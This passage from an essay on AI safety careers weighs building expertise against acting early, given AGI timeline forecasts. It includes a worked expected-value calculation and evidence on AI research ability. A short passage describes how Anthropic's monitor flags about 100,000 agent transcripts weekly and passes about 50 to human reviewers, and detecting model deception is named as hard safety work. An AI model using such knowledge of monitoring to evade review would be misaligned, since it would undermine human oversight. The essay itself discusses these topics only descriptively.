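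Experience is probably the harder part to supply. *AI safety is maturing* suggests that the field may have plenty of motivated junior generalists but lack senior professionals who have built up judgement over years in management, communications or policy. Experienced people also find it hard to move into the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years in fields such as law and operations, who called entering AI safety their most complicated career transition. So AI safety can be short of generalists and still value long experience. A chief of staff who has run three organisations has spent years getting good at something, as both Ngo and Karnofsky would advise.

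AI safety research also lacks experienced people. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. The hardest skill to develop was research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and judge priorities without constant guidance. Interviewees also said that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. They expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people with judgement, project managers and people who turn research into policy. These are the impressions of a small group, but they suggest the field needs deep research expertise as well as more generalists.

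Ngo doesn't dismiss generalist skills. He learned at DeepMind that he had dramatically underrated "soft skills", such as knowing how to make unusual things happen within a bureaucracy.

### One graduate, different advice

Suppose a mathematics graduate wants to help with AI safety. She is good at proofs, has written little code, and enjoyed organising a student conference. In 2019 Ngo would probably have suggested a PhD in the area that most fascinated her, if the area offered enough leverage and she could find a good supervisor. By 2023 he would have told her to learn to code, replicate a paper and see how quickly she improved.

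Karnofsky would ask whether she was better at the mathematics or the conference, and which she had liked more. If it was the conference, he might suggest she join a small, growing company. Hutchinson would ask which problem she most wanted to solve and what was holding back progress on it, then encourage her to apply both for jobs that work on it directly and for jobs that would build relevant career capital. Todd would suggest a short course on AI safety and conversations with people at organisations that interest her. She could ask them how to become a strong candidate within three months, then apply widely. If nothing came of it, she would spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

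She can try several of these before choosing. If the replication goes slowly and bores her, but everyone from the conference wants to work with her again, Ngo and Karnofsky would probably both tell her to pursue organising.

They might disagree if she turned out to be brilliant at number theory and saw no way to use it in AI safety. Karnofsky would probably be happy for her to stay, as long as she kept enough savings and flexibility to leave when someone needed her. Hutchinson would want her to look for a more pressing problem now. Ngo probably wouldn't recommend number theory for its own sake, but he might suggest that she try alignment theory, which he thinks requires exceptional mathematical ability.

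## Is it worth spending years on expertise if AGI may come soon?

Ngo expected AGI soon when he wrote *AGI safety career advice*, but he didn't tell people to skip a PhD. He did set the condition that the supervisor should welcome alignment-relevant research, which means the student does some useful work during the PhD instead of relying on the years after it.

Ngo did want people going into policy to hurry. He suggested taking ordinary advice about government careers and working out "how to go faster", because he expected people to become increasingly stressed about AI. He recommended short master's degrees and policy fellowships as quick routes towards mid-career jobs, and thought even a little visible AI expertise, such as a computer science degree, would help.

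A student who read the post and started a four-year PhD that autumn would finish in 2027. Some forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in the same year.

### How soon is soon?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They all say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than AGI.

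Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 at under 4%.

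The estimate is rough, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their simple extrapolations gave arrival dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

These forecasts can change a lot during a single degree. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A student can't redesign a PhD every quarter, so a plan that works for a range of dates is better than one that is ideal for the latest forecast.

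Other researchers expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't give a date for AGI. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, although he also finds a sudden explosion in AI capabilities credible.

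These views differ partly on when AI will be able to do an expert's work and partly on how much human work will matter afterwards. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, someone who understands how a regulator or a ministry works could remain useful for years after AI overtakes human researchers. On the faster view, much of the chance to influence events may come before then, while people are still deciding how to build these systems and whether to slow down.

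### Which year should you aim for?

Benjamin Todd set out three scenarios in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the first, the people at the leading AI companies are right, and an automated AI researcher arrives within a couple of years. AI could then speed up its own development, leading to AGI in about 2028 to 2030. In the second, the people at these companies have overlooked some bottlenecks and growth in computing power slows, so the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s. In the third, current methods yield smaller and smaller gains and become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

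Some people argue that you should act as if the first scenario is true. The world would be least prepared for it, so each person working on the problem would make more difference. If it turns out to be false, you can find something else to do, and you probably won't have lost too many other options.

Todd thinks this is less convincing for a student who has just started college and might not graduate before 2029. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through the government could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. So the student may do better to bet on the second scenario, even at the risk of being too late.

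He combines the two arguments by comparing a person's ability to help, which rises with experience, with the leverage of work on AI, which falls as the problem becomes less neglected. The best year to aim for is when the two cross, which he thinks is a little later for most people than the shortest scenario suggests.

A more exact method is to compare how fast ability and leverage are changing. Suppose that a person's impact in a given year is their ability multiplied by their leverage, and that leverage falls by 30% a year. A student whose ability grows by 50% a year gains slightly from waiting, because 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. A senior official whose ability grows by 5% a year loses about a quarter of their impact with each year of waiting, because 1.05 × 0.7 ≈ 0.74. The best time to act is when ability is growing just fast enough to make up for the fall in leverage.

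This is why Todd gives students and senior people different advice. Younger people can still build career capital quickly, so by default he would have them focus on the somewhat longer scenarios. Established people have less to gain from more preparation and can concentrate on the short ones. He doesn't think most people should treat the next three years as all that matters, but he sees a case for much more urgency than ten years ago. The host of the SuperDataScience podcast told Todd that his book treats both over-preparing and acting too early as failure modes.

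The argument's weak point is its assumption that beginners can contribute little. If Ngo's six-month estimate for governance research is right, a student could contribute even in the shortest scenario. The case for waiting is much stronger for work that depends on seniority, such as running a government department.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that someone can start work now and produce 1 unit of impact a year until AGI arrives. Or they can train for k years, producing nothing, and then produce m units a year. If AGI arrives after T years, starting now gives T units and training gives m(T − k). Training wins if

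T > mk / (m − 1)

A four-year PhD that triples a person's yearly impact is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 12 / 2, or 6, years away. If the PhD makes them ten times as productive, about the gain Ngo suggested in 2019 for people who built expertise elsewhere, the threshold falls to 40 / 9, or about 4.4 years. It can't fall below four years, because the person has to finish the PhD before benefiting from it.

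Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the person has to weigh several possible dates. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance it arrives in 3 years, a 30% chance in 8 and a 20% chance in 25, and that training would triple their impact.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Units from starting now | Units from training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 3 | 0 |
| 8 years | 30% | 8 | 12 |
| 25 years | 20% | 25 | 63 |
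| Expected total | | 8.9 | 16.2 |

Training has a much higher expected value than starting now, even though half the time it achieves nothing. But most of that value comes from the 25-year case. If the person rules out that case and sees a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 3 years and a 40% chance that it arrives in 8, the totals are nearly equal, at 5.0 for starting now and 4.8 for training.

The calculation so far treats a year of work as equally valuable in every case. People who focus on short timelines usually disagree, because they think fewer people would be ready if AGI came soon. If work in the 3-year case counts ten times as much, starting now gives 22.4 units, while training still gives 16.2. The two options are equal when work in that case counts about six times as much. So two people who agree on when AGI is likely to arrive can still make opposite choices, because they disagree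 about how much an extra person would matter if it came soon.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that people who start now never improve, since in practice they learn on the job. If their output doubled after four years, training first would lead to more output only if AGI took more than 8 years, and its lead in the example would shrink to 16.2 against 14.3. Someone who would learn almost as much in a job as in a PhD has little reason to do the PhD first.

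Assuming that training produces nothing is also unrealistic. If the PhD student does alignment research worth half a unit a year, training scores higher when AGI takes more than 5 years. It also scores higher, by 24.7 to 22.4, when work in the 3-year case counts tenfold, because the student now achieves something in that case. Ngo's condition about the supervisor can therefore matter more than the choice between a PhD and a job.

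The example also assumes that work stops mattering when AGI arrives and that the person would otherwise be equally productive every year. It omits the risk of dropping out and the possibility that a bad first job teaches habits they later have to unlearn. It also assumes that what they learn will keep its value until AGI arrives, which is becoming harder to believe for some kinds of research.

### What expertise is worth when AI does research

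AI can already beat human experts at one important part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight new, open-ended AI research problems and tested how well they chose experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't win just by writing better code. Each attempt ended after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

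They compared 20 models with 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning that it needed less than half the computing power to reach the same score, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. The typical expert would be further behind. The efficiency figure is imprecise because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

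The leading models need less and less computing power to get a result on this test. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores are still doubling about every 14.6 months.

AI companies increasingly use these abilities in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes ways to track how much of the company's research is done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures.

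To get these numbers, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated how automated it was. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to judge that model's contribution, and a human rater might have distinguished helping from leading differently. But if the company used the same method throughout, only a very large error could explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

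All of this makes it risky to spend four years learning only how to run experiments on problems someone else has chosen. But TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a good problem, and the evidence on that question is more favourable to human experts.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals that an AI model had written. From these ratings they built 92 pairs in which one proposal was judged better. They estimate that a human researcher would pick that proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. However, they kept only cases where researchers tended to agree and felt confident, so the gap may be different on harder choices. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

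There is a similar pattern in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Because this tests how well models predict what researchers will do, an excellent original idea that nobody pursued would count against a model.

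Experts may also be needed to notice when AI research is bad. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers think there is a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved rapidly. Much AI safety work is hard to verify. Baig and colleagues give the example of detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends.

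The need for experts to check AI doesn't guarantee jobs for many of them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week for a closer look, and passes only about 50 to human reviewers. Reading 50 transcripts takes few people, though each reviewer's judgement could matter a great deal. Expertise could become more valuable for the few best experts and less valuable for everyone else, which would make research even more heavy-tailed than Ngo described.

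It is also unclear how long humans will stay better than AI at choosing questions. One extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, based on research taste, puts the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. If that is right, a student who starts a PhD now to develop good taste will probably lose the advantage before graduating, but if progress is slower, they might have a decade to use it.

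Researchers presumably learn which questions are promising partly by running experiments and seeing which fail, but beginners can now leave much of that work to AI. Replicating published papers, as Ngo suggests, still makes sense as practice, but only for someone who does enough of the work to learn from it. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, similarly told Barber that AI researchers at all levels should learn to replicate interesting papers from scratch.

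### What Ngo said later

When Ngo told Barber that talented people should pursue what interests them, he also said that most of his advice was "not that dependent on AGI". He may have said this before forecasts shortened so sharply. Barber's guide is undated, but some other people in it expected AI to take much longer than Lifland and colleagues now do. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI, for example, gave a 50% chance that AI would be as good as most people at most remote tasks by 2035.

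He didn't explain it, and his 2023 advice about PhDs clearly did depend on when AGI would arrive. Ken Stanley, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Barber one possible reason to follow your interests anyway, which is that every path is now risky. Another is that people fascinated by a subject usually start making things in it straight away, as Ngo did when he began writing during his master's. They lose less if AGI comes early than people who spend the same years collecting credentials for a job they hope to get.

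Ngo also expected AI to automate remote tasks that take an hour or a day before those that take a month or a year. If so, someone who can keep a long project on track should stay useful for longer than someone who is good at its individual steps. This roughly fits the evidence from 2026, though AI already beats experts at some tasks that take days.

Ngo told Barber there would be "very high returns" to adapting fast when things change. Expertise may help with this, even though it takes years to build, because someone who knows a field well may be quicker to see what a new development means for it, as the specialist mathematicians seem to have been after the Soviet collapse. The danger is being unable to leave the field. Committing for a couple of years at a time, as Ngo suggested in 2019, deals with this better than a plan whose benefits come only after ten.

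Ngo also recommended building close working relationships, because he thought groups who trust each other and collaborate honestly could do incredible things with AI. Such trust also takes time to build, but people can develop it while doing useful work.
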